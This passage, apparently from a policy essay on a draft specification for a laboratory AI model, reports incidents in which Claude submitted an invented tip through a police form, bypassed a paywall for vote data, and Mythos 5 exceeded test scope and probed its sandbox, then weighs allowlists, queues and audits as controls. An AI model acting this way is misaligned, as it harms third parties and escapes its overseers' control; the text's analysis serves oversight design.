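*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the form belonged to a police department and that Claude had invented the tip it submitted. The review that found these cases covered some tests in which Anthropic had deliberately enabled internet access.

The draft would have prevented all four, but only by forbidding the assistant to use the web. Suppose the managers relax this and let it read websites from an approved list. The message queue would still catch the form if the software treats a submitted form as an outgoing message. The commands are harder to catch, because an approved website can have a flaw too, so the list would also have to restrict what the assistant may do on each site. For shortened links, the software would have to check the page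 the assistant finally reaches as well as the address it requests.

The unpaid fee would not appear in the laboratory's accounts. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude obtained aggregate vote counts from a dashboard whose data is normally sold. Claude did not see or change any voter registration records. Since no money left the account, the money balance would have closed. To find the problem, an auditor would have to compare the data the assistant used with a record of what the laboratory had permission to use.

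Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but as Rijo points out, the company doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. An auditor therefore couldn't apply the draft's cap on ignored effects, because even small effects can't be totaled without knowing how many there were. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. According to Rijo, the company reports that the new tools blocked every case it described.

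A related incident was more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Checking for an open connection would not have helped, because the connection was supposed to be open. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

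### Failures that no written boundary would stop

Some systems will cross a boundary they have read and understood. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 probed the limits of its enclosure in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Better training helps, but a laboratory can't tell from the specification which kind of model it has bought. The draft therefore enforces its most important limits outside the assistant, by withholding connections it shouldn't use and having the purchasing software block unauthorized spending.

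Even these barriers work only if the assistant can't get around them, which Mateusz warns is true of any restriction added after training. A system trained only on chemistry might meet that condition better than a general-purpose model such as Mythos 5. If the managers install a general-purpose model anyway, no clause can remove its abilities. They would be relying on the purchasing software, the network equipment and the auditor to be more secure than the systems that Claude broke into.

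Harm can also pass through a permitted connection, for instance if the person who reviews the message queue approves a harmful letter because it is convincing. Better records don't do much to prevent this, since the failure is in the reviewer's judgment.

The second danger that Mateusz named, a drug with disastrous consequences, could arise without any violation. The assistant might test a compound properly, report the results honestly and get approval for each step, and the drug might still harm patients ten years later. Organoids can't reveal every long-term effect. Mateusz's safeguard is to follow promising results with comprehensive trials in animals and people, and to think carefully about harms that might appear only in the long run or in patients the trials didn't represent.
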